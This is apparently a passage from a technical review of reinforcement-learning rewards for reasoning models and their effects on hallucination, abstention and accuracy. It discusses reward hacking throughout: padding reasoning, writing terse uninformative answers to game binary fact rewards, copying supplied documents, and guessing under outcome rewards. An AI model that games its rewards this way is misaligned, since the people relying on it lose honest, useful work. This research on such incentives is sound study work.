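The penalty for mentioning the answer was meant to stop the model from copying it into the reasoning. But it also penalized any trace that worked out the right number, which separated the reasoning from the answer. Ahmadi and colleagues blame the three failures on strong penalties that ignored correctness. That explanation does not fit the brevity reward, which they describe as a bonus for correct answers. Each result comes from a single run, so unstable training could have caused some of the damage.

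### The three-line reward and its audit

The reward for at least three lines is the best reason not to dismiss text-feature rewards altogether. It gives 3 for three or more non-empty lines, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if the reasoning section is missing. It does not check whether any line is true or relevant, yet accuracy was 21 points higher with it than with the fixed rewards alone.

The answer check probably kept the line reward from doing harm. A correct number earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1.5, so with equal formatting, a correct answer after one line scored 4, while a wrong answer after three lines scored 1.5. The line reward also stopped growing at three lines, so a policy could not keep raising its score by adding steps, as it can when a process reward sums step scores. Once every response in a group had at least three lines, they all got the same bonus, which GRPO cancels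 when it subtracts the group's mean.

The researchers checked whether the trained model was padding its reasoning. On the 1,319 test questions, it wrote an average of 6.5 lines when it was right and 5.5 when it was wrong. Arithmetic appeared in 63 percent of the lines in correct responses and 51 percent of those in wrong ones. They concluded that the model was not simply padding with empty lines.

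That conclusion is correct but weak, because the program already ignored empty lines, so padding with them would have earned no reward. A model would more plausibly add lines of filler text, and the audit doesn't measure how many lines were necessary. It also gives no line counts for a model trained without this reward, so it can't show whether the reward changed how the model reasoned. Correct answers had more arithmetic, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the extra lines made them correct. The researchers say that the audit does not rule out subtler hacks.

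Some of the 21-point gain may also reflect formatting. The main score counted an answer only if it appeared between the required tags. When the researchers accepted a number from anywhere in the response, the score of a model trained with three of the best programs together rose from 58.5 to 67.7 percent, while that of the model with the three-line reward rose only from 64.9 to 66.9. They don't report this looser score for the fixed rewards alone, so the model behind the 43.8 percent baseline could have given many correct answers outside the tags. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an untrained copy of the same base model still scored 71.5 percent on GSM8K when reward hacking was at its worst. The two studies used different prompts and selection methods, but the comparison suggests that the 43.8 percent baseline was unusually low.

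The researchers also chose the best of the 50 rewards using the same test questions on which they report its accuracy. This favors lucky runs, although luck alone is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap. The result therefore supports combining a small, capped reward for written working with an answer check, at least for school mathematics. Rewarding three lines of working might encourage a model to do the arithmetic, but factual questions have no equivalent step, and three lines about the wrong author would earn the full bonus.

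### Does "wait" help?

Models can become much more accurate without writing "wait", a word reasoning models often use before they reconsider a step. The word is an obvious target for a reward, much as "I agree" was in the confidence training for debate. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word still appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent while using it four times in 2.4 million tokens, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format.

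The habit of using the word mostly comes from training text. Of 14 models that did not use the word before training on written reasoning traces, 13 adopted it. Where a base model already used the word, reinforcement learning sometimes made it much more frequent. In one version of OLMo-3, an openly documented model, its frequency rose from 5 to 13 per 1,000 tokens as accuracy rose from 52 to 85 percent. That run alone doesn't show that the word caused the gain, and another training recipe removed the word from a model that had learned it through imitation.

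Within a single model, "wait" is more common in failed attempts. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely models were to begin a new paragraph with particular words. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave "wait" a probability of 25.8 percent in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4 percent in those that ended in a right one. "Therefore" was less likely in the wrong traces, at 1.6 percent, than in the right ones, at 4.1 percent. Hard problems probably produce both more errors and more second thoughts, so this doesn't mean that writing "wait" causes mistakes, and rewarding "therefore" wouldn't make a model's conclusions sound.

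The same word can also serve different purposes, and a program that counts the word would reward them equally. Hwang and colleagues tracked the model's probability of giving the correct answer at each point in a trace and found that it often jumped suddenly. When the model wrote "wait" before the jump, it tended to open another line of reasoning, but when it wrote "wait" afterward, it was usually rechecking an answer it had already reached.

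Experiments that add or remove the word "wait" are more informative than counts of it. Hwang and colleagues describe a method that inserts "wait" to make a model reason for longer, but any improvement could come from the extra reasoning rather than the word. Kou and colleagues cite a study in which suppressing such words only slightly reduced the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. In their own test, they had models continue a partial solution that was either correct or contained an inserted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at marking the error with "wait" or a similar word, so the words carried some information about mistakes. But it also became more likely to write them when nothing was wrong.

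## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning make models state more falsehoods?

Rewarding only the final answer works well in mathematics. On factual questions, however, a model can increase its reward by answering more often, even if it knows no more than before. Several studies report that models hallucinate more after reasoning training, and others report the opposite, in one case about the same model.

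Language models state falsehoods even before reinforcement learning starts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that learning to predict text produces errors even if the text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least 20 percent of all birthdays wrong.

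Later training can add falsehoods in three ways. It can lengthen answers, which can add falsehoods even when a larger share of the claims is true. A model that makes 10 claims per answer, 90 percent of them true, states one falsehood per answer, while one that makes 30 claims, 95 percent of them true, states 1.5. Training can also make a model abstain less often. Finally, it can put false claims into the reasoning behind a right answer, as in the trace that named Mary Wollstonecraft as the author of *Frankenstein* and still reached "London".

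### When guessing pays

An outcome reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the probability p of being right is above zero. If the reward instead subtracts c for each wrong answer, a guess has an expected reward of p − c(1−p), which is better than abstaining only when p exceeds c/(1+c). SimpleQA's alternative score uses this kind of penalty.

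Suppose a policy gives eight responses to the *Frankenstein* question. Two correctly answer "London", four name a wrong city and two abstain, so its guesses are right a third of the time. Each cell shows the reward, followed by the GRPO advantage.

| Response | No penalty | Penalty of 1 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | 1 → +1.73 | 1 → +1.51 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 → −0.58 | −1 → −0.90 |
| Abstains (2) | 0 → −0.58 | 0 → +0.30 |

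Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstaining as much as it discourages a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, guessing scores better than abstaining on average only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. These guesses don't reach that threshold, so training encourages abstaining. A penalty of 0.25 would lower the threshold to 20%, and training would favor guessing again.

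Both rewards also reinforce "London", so the policy may learn this fact. But only the habit of guessing or abstaining can carry over to facts outside the training questions.

A developer can instead reward abstention. If abstaining earns a and an error earns 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p exceeds a. Shifting or scaling every reward by the same amount doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so this has the same effect as an error penalty of a/(1−a). For example, an abstention reward of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Its experiments included mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

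Benchmarks create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited ones, including MATH and GPQA, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues point out that on such tests, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. They want to change how the main benchmarks score answers, because adding a few more hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive in place.

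### From o1 to o3

OpenAI uses large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to reason. OpenAI (2025) published results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. The last column is 100 percent minus the other two.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
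| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

The card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But accuracy and hallucination rate would then add up to 100 percent, and they don't, so both are probably shares of all questions, with the remainder probably being questions the model declined. On that reading, o3 attempted 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1, with 12 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost a fixed penalty, o3 would outscore o1 only if the penalty were below 12/17, or about 0.71 points.

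The change was smaller on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose from 47 percent for o1 to 49 percent for o3, and the hallucination rate rose from 44 to 51 percent. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims, both accurate and inaccurate, and called for more research into the cause. On short questions, making more claims probably means attempting more answers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 is a reasoning model too.

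These models are now well over a year old, and their scores can't be read as a trend alongside those of current models. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of work available by the end of August 2026, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that companies' hallucination figures apply to particular systems and the test protocols used at the time. Vectara, for example, has changed both the documents and the evaluation in its tests of document summaries, so a lower rate on a later version of the test doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more factual. The FACTS leaderboard scored two generations of Gemini on the same test, and the newer one answered more questions correctly from memory. But its accuracy alone doesn't show how many of its other responses were false and how many were abstentions.

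### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. All four models refused less often than before training on all three sets. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on flawed word problems fell from 30 to 8 percent.

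In one test problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that condition, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The remedy was to replace a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward the model for refusing to answer them. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

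| Test | Ordinary training (%) | With 10% unanswerable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, flawed word problems | 1 | 81 |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 1 | 94 |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90 | 88 |
| Accuracy, MATH | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 (competition) | 55 | 47 |

The comparison is well controlled because the two versions differ only in a tenth of their training data. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the data. When they made up 50 percent, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36 to 25 percent. Bad examples could explain some of that loss, because about 13 percent of the rewritten problems the researchers checked were not properly unanswerable.

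The factual set behind the 94 percent figure contained only questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100 percent. All the answerable questions were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model would still answer a factual question when it knew the answer.

Rewarding refusals only on unanswerable questions also leaves an incentive to guess. If a question has probability u of being unanswerable, and the model has probability p of being right when it is answerable, then refusing has an expected reward of u and answering has an expected reward of (1−u)p. For a plainly answerable question, such as where Mary Shelley was born, u is zero, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. The training rewards a model for recognizing unanswerable questions, which is a different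 skill from recognizing what it doesn't know.

### Twelve models on three hallucination tests

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) makes the broadest claim that reasoning training increases hallucination. Li and Ng compared twelve models in six pairs, each with a reasoning model and a counterpart without large-scale reasoning training. A judge model decided whether each answer was truthful on TruthfulQA (817 questions) and HalluQA (450 questions in Chinese). On the question-answering part of HaluEval (10,000 items), the tested model had to pick the factually correct one of two candidate answers.

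Li and Ng report dramatically higher hallucination rates after reasoning training. These are the rates for three of the pairs:

| Pair | TruthfulQA (%) | HaluEval (%) | HalluQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 29.4 → 48.2 | 40.9 → 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 → 93.1 | 61.6 → 88.4 | 68.0 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.6 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 85.4 | 87.8 → 95.4 |

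Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled models, which learn by imitating R1's reasoning traces, so their results are evidence about imitation. In this table, the distilled Qwen model's rates rose by 27 to 30 points, compared with 8 to 19 for R1. The distilled Llama model's rate rose much more than R1's on TruthfulQA, but not elsewhere in the table.

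On HaluEval, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was wrong 88 percent of the time, while picking one of the two answers at random would be wrong 50 percent of the time. Many of its responses probably had no usable answer, perhaps because they ran too long or ignored the required format, and the scoring counted them as errors. It is unlikely that the model could identify the right answers but picked the wrong ones. Failing to answer is a fault, but a different one from stating a falsehood.

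To look for causes, the researchers read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. Most of the errors came from incorrect intermediate steps. In the next most common type of error, the reasoning was correct but the final answer contradicted it. Because the sample contained only wrong answers, it couldn't reveal false claims in responses that reached the right answer. The main tests also didn't separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of fewer abstentions.

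### Why sparse rewards might cause hallucination

Li and Ng attribute the problem to outcome rewards and give three mathematical reasons. One is that training updates are noisy. If a model is right with probability p, the variance of its training update is proportional to p(1−p). This expression is largest when p is one half and shrinks as p falls, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the variance is extremely high when right answers are rare. However, the variance relative to the square of the average update is (1−p)/p, which rises from 1 when p is one half to 99 when p is 1 percent. At 1 percent, all eight responses in a GRPO group are wrong 92 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from them.

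They also argue that a policy must keep its outputs varied to find rare right answers, and that this variety produces more fabrications. The need for variety is closer to an assumption than a result. In practice, reinforcement learning often makes outputs less varied, according to several studies that Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*.

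The remaining argument is that a policy can get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer, because every reward is then zero and nothing pushes it to change. This is correct, but it only explains why training might fail to remove a falsehood, not why it would add one. The guessing incentive explains an increase more directly. None of the three arguments covers a policy that can abstain.

### FSPO: crediting each sentence separately

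Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), is one of several rewards built on claim verification. It splits a trace into sentences and has a verifier model compare each with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for the whole response is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

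where the answer earns 1 or 0, N is the number of sentences and f is each sentence's score. FSPO computes the usual GRPO advantage from this reward, then changes its sign for some sentences. A false sentence in a response with a positive advantage gets a negative one, and a true sentence in a response with a negative advantage gets a positive one. Neutral sentences keep the advantage of the response.

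The four *Frankenstein* traces show what this changes. Suppose each trace that gives an answer has one sentence about the author and one about that person's birthplace, and the verifier has evidence on both.

| Trace | Reward | Advantage | Words of true sentences | Words of false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Percy Shelley, Horsham | 0 | −0.90 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| B: Mary Shelley, London | 2 | +1.51 | +1.51 | none |
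| C: Mary Wollstonecraft, London | 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| D: abstains | 0 | −0.90 | none | none |

Training with FSPO makes the false statement about Wollstonecraft less probable, whereas the outcome reward reinforced it. But FSPO still discourages abstaining. Trace D, which abstains, keeps its advantage of −0.90 because FSPO, like the outcome reward, gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

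The researchers trained three models on 2,000 multi-hop questions with evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems, which received only the answer reward. These are the scores before and after for two of the models:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Base (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 38.2 → 58.4 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval, correct choices | 48.0 → 83.0 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
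| HalluQA, truthful answers | 39.5 → 52.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 35.7 → 75.5 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Comparing FSPO with untrained models exaggerates the benefit of checking facts, since any training could teach a model to give a usable answer. A fairer comparison is with two versions of Qwen trained on the same data, one with ordinary GRPO and the other with the factuality reward but without the sign changes. FSPO did better than both on MATH-500 and HaluEval, which suggests that crediting individual sentences helped. This comparison covered only one base model and one of the three hallucination sets.

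FSPO's traces also had higher factuality scores than GRPO's at a similar length. This is the study's most direct evidence about false claims within the reasoning, regardless of whether the final answer is correct. But FSPO trains models to raise factuality scores, so an independent check of the same traces would be more convincing. HaluEval accuracy improved with up to 2,000 factual questions in the training data, but results were mediocre with 4,000 and 8,000.

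### Does the full training pipeline change the picture?

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups models by training method. Some first learned to imitate reasoning traces and then went through reinforcement learning, while others went through only one of these stages. The researchers tested the models' accuracy on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, without giving them any documents. The table shows two pairs from each group.

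| Training | Pair | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
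| Imitation only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four reasoning models trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on both tests. The three trained only with reinforcement learning all lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and the five trained only by imitation had lower average accuracy across the two tests.

Both Hu and colleagues and Li and Ng found that distilled models did worse, so the two studies conflict less than Hu and colleagues suggest. Their clearest disagreement is about R1, which scored higher than V3 in one study and lower in the other, but the studies used different tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of facts, and a long reasoning trace gives a model more chances to recall them. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and HaluEval tests whether it can reject a false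 answer. R1 could be better than V3 at recall and worse at the other two tasks.

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, so their measure counts abstentions and unfinished answers along with falsehoods. In one example, DeepMath-Zero repeated a false quotation until it reached its output limit, without giving an answer. Such repetition appeared in 14.7 percent of its wrong TriviaQA responses, compared with 5.8 percent for GLM-4-Z1-32B. DeepMath-Zero's final answer also contradicted its reasoning in 4.3 percent of wrong responses, compared with 1.0 percent for GLM-4-Z1-32B. These faults were too rare to explain most of DeepMath-Zero's errors.

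The pairs weren't controlled experiments either. V3 is a finished chat model, not the base from which R1's training started. The two versions of Qwen3-32B were the same model with its reasoning mode on or off, so comparing them tests the effect of thinking before an answer, not the effect of training. The researchers acknowledge that they trained no models and that a stricter study would control the data and training settings.

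The paper suggests that one-stage training damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Without that match, confidence is a poor guide to when a guess is worth making. The paper measures confidence by how often ten answers agreed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B and widened from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero. The paper also claims that the damage extends to the models' internal states, based on the accuracy of a probe that predicts whether an answer will be right. But nine of the ten published probe accuracies are identical to TriviaQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper, which looks like a copying error, so the claim needs new figures.

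### The missing matched comparison

A convincing demonstration of harm would change one thing in a model's training and find that its reasoning improved while its factual reliability fell. Yu and colleagues turned this into a formal criterion. With ΔR for the change in reasoning ability, ΔF for the change in factual reliability, and δ for the smallest change that matters on each scale, it requires

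$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

The two versions must start from the same model and be tested on the same questions with the same graders. None of the 58 sources that the survey checked against this criterion met it, even with looser requirements for thresholds and statistical reporting. The survey notes that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. The refusal experiments come close because they tested the same models before and after training, but a drop in refusals on flawed questions doesn't directly measure accuracy on ordinary facts.

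Longer answers make it especially hard to compare how often models state falsehoods. Yu and colleagues cite tests of long-form writing in which R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than selected counterparts. But the models' answers differed in detail, and more detailed answers contain more claims that can be wrong. The number of false claims per answer could therefore rise even if each claim were as reliable as before.

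Comparisons within a single model also give mixed results. In one study that the survey cites, extra reasoning improved recall, but traces containing a wrong fact ended in the right answer less often. Hard questions could cause both the wrong fact and the wrong answer, so this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Another study varied how long models could think and found that accuracy and hallucination didn't rise or fall steadily with thinking time, partly because the models' willingness to answer also changed.

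## What happens when the reward checks the facts?

Several methods reward a model for making true claims. FSPO compares each sentence of a trace with Wikipedia. Some others score whole paragraphs, which have no single final answer to compare with a reference. Nearly all the evidence on these methods concerns factual answers rather than mathematics.

### From a response to a score

VeriScore, an automatic checker, can compute such a reward. Suppose a policy writes, "Mary Shelley, who was born in London, published *Frankenstein* in 1820." A language model splits this into two verifiable claims, that she was born in London and that she published the book in 1820. A program searches the web for each claim, and a model decides whether the results support it. Only the first claim is true, so the response should get a precision of 0.5, which GRPO can use as a reward.

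In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the errors that each stage makes. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. The choice of evidence mattered more. If a search finds no support for a true claim, VeriScore gives it the same label as a false one. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

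Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A reward based on VeriScore's labels would often penalize claims that the evidence supports.

VeriScore also doesn't measure relevance. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered the precision of long responses by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a more varied set of questions. These drops are upper bounds, because the relevance filter also removed many relevant claims.

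Checking every response during training is also slow. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model on about 4,000 questions with four responses to each. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, so checking all 16,000 in sequence would take 22 days. They ran the searches and model calls in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds per response, or less than a day in total. The checking used 32 graphics processors, as many as the training.

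### Precision, detail and relevance

Before training anything, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared existing models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 versus 30.7), so its lower precision was not simply a result of giving more correct detail.

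Rewarding precision alone invites the shortcut already familiar from FActScore, which is to say very little. A policy can also add true claims that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers' reward addresses both problems:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

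Here T is the number of claims and F is the number supported. The value of w is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead.

Suppose one answer makes 2 claims, both true, and another makes 20, of which 18 are true. Leaving relevance aside, their scores are:

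| Score | 2 of 2 true | 18 of 20 true |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, F/T | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Precision plus detail term, λ = 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Smoothed precision, F/(T+1) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Smoothed precision plus detail term, λ = 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.15 |

The short answer scores higher on plain precision, but the detail term puts the longer answer ahead once λ exceeds about 0.054. The actual reward uses smoothed precision, which ranks the longer answer higher even without a detail term, because the extra 1 in the denominator lowers a two-claim answer's score by a third.

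Smoothing matters less in longer answers, where the detail term can outweigh the precision lost to extra errors. An answer with 20 true claims out of 20 has a smoothed precision of 0.95, and one with 45 out of 50 has 0.88. Adding the detail term at λ = 0.1 brings their scores to 1.257 and 1.265, so the policy gets slightly more reward for the answer with five false claims.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most precise responses, then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward. The table shows averages over the six question sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

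| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

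The paper's main result is for the reward that combines precision and relevance. The hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell by 23.1 percentage points, and the number of supported claims rose by 23 percent. The detail term can't explain that rise, because its weight, λ, was zero. Smoothing probably can't either, since going from 30 to 40 claims at the same precision raises the smoothed score by less than 1 percent.

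Rewarding precision alone made answers less relevant but no less detailed. Adding a reward for detail without a relevance check made them even less relevant. Precision and detail both rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9 percent. The model had added true but less relevant general statements. Answers did lose detail in the imitation stage, where choosing the most precise responses cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

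### All-or-nothing rewards and checklists

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a verifier model to compare the whole response with retrieved documents. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This check is two to four times faster than VeriScore and makes different errors. It doesn't penalize true claims that lack evidence, but it also misses false claims that no document contradicts.

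This reward encourages a model to leave out doubtful claims. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, a response with 30 claims has a 21 percent chance of containing no errors, compared with 51 percent for a response with 13. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

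The researchers also trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward. Its hallucination rate on biographies fell from 76.2 to 51.7 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for the binary reward. But its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas the binary reward left it at 53.9. The researchers don't mention a relevance term when they describe the VeriScore reward, so this result supports the finding that rewarding precision alone makes the model less useful, but it doesn't test the combined reward.

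Binary rewards can also be hacked. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model wrote brief, uninformative answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, saw a similar effect with a reward of 1 for answers in which every factual sentence was supported. For Qwen3-4B, the share of such answers rose from 21 to 41 percent, but coverage of the key points a good answer should include fell from 46 to 33 percent.

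Their remedy was a checklist of key points for each question. A reward combining factual support, the checklist and relevance raised coverage to 50 percent, although only 27 percent of answers were fully supported. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage to 55 percent but cut the share of fully supported answers to 10 percent. When models wrote biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers stayed near zero under every reward. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the models' knowledge that the training didn't fill.

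*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a simpler approach to the same trade-off, in which each true claim earns a reward of 1 − ε and each false one earns −ε. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of being true exceeds ε. If the reward is instead precision, the share of claims that are true, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds the response's current precision. A response that is 90 percent accurate would then lose expected reward by adding a claim with an 85 percent chance of being true.

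When a reward checks claims against supplied documents, a model has another shortcut: it can copy the documents, since copied text is nearly always supported. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that policies exploit such rewards this way, and that common defenses only shift the problem. Repetition is a related risk. The reward for *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model, merges redundant claims before scoring them and gives more weight to the claims most central to the response.

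### KnowRL and the claims inside the trace

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) fact-checks the reasoning trace instead of the finished answer. It uses GPT-4o-mini to split each trace into atomic facts and check them against a collection of reference knowledge. The share of facts that are supported is a process reward between 0 and 1. KnowRL adds this to a format reward of 1 or −1 and an answer reward of 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

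The four *Frankenstein* traces show how much the fact check can change. The table is based on the earlier count of true claims and the assumption that all four traces have the right format.

| Trace | Answer reward | Fact reward | Total → advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Percy Shelley, Horsham | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 → −1.46 |
| B: Mary Shelley, London | 2 | 1 | 4.0 → +1.10 |
| C: Mary Wollstonecraft, London | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 → +0.73 |
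| D: abstains | 1 | 0 | 2.0 → −0.37 |

Training still reinforces C, though less than B, because C's right answer outweighs its false claim about the author. FSPO avoids this by assigning separate advantages to false sentences.

Ren and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on 300 SimpleQA questions. For the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers fell from 78.0 to 57.7 percent after training, and refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 percent. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after training, so it made fewer errors only because it refused more often.

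The effects on reasoning were mixed in single runs. The distilled model's accuracy fell from 40.9 to 36.9 percent on GPQA but rose from 30.0 to 33.3 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The other model, Skywork-OR1, improved from 37.4 to 42.4 percent on GPQA and from 26.7 to 36.7 percent on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When the researchers averaged over five sampled responses per question, all four scores rose, by 1.5 to 4.7 points. The training therefore doesn't seem to have harmed scientific or mathematical answers.

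Removing parts of the reward shows which of them reduced errors. These are results for the distilled model, in percent:

| Reward | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA refused | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0 | 24.0 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| Format and facts | 80.7 | 17.3 | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| Format and answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| All three | 57.7 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| All three, but −1 for refusing | 78.7 | 20.3 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

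Checking facts without rewarding refusals led to more wrong answers. Nearly all of the reduction in wrong answers came from the answer reward, which gives credit for refusing, and the reduction disappeared when refusing lost the model a point. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, adding the fact check to the format and answer rewards raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0 to 58.3 percent. The best GPQA score came with the fact check, so the check may help reasoning more than recall, but each result comes from one run.

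### What an abstention earns

In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a judge compares the final answer with a reference instead of checking claims. The policy earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. The table compares this reward with the others for short answers. Guessing earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above the value in the last column.

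| Reward | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, answer reward only | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary, retrieval-based | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

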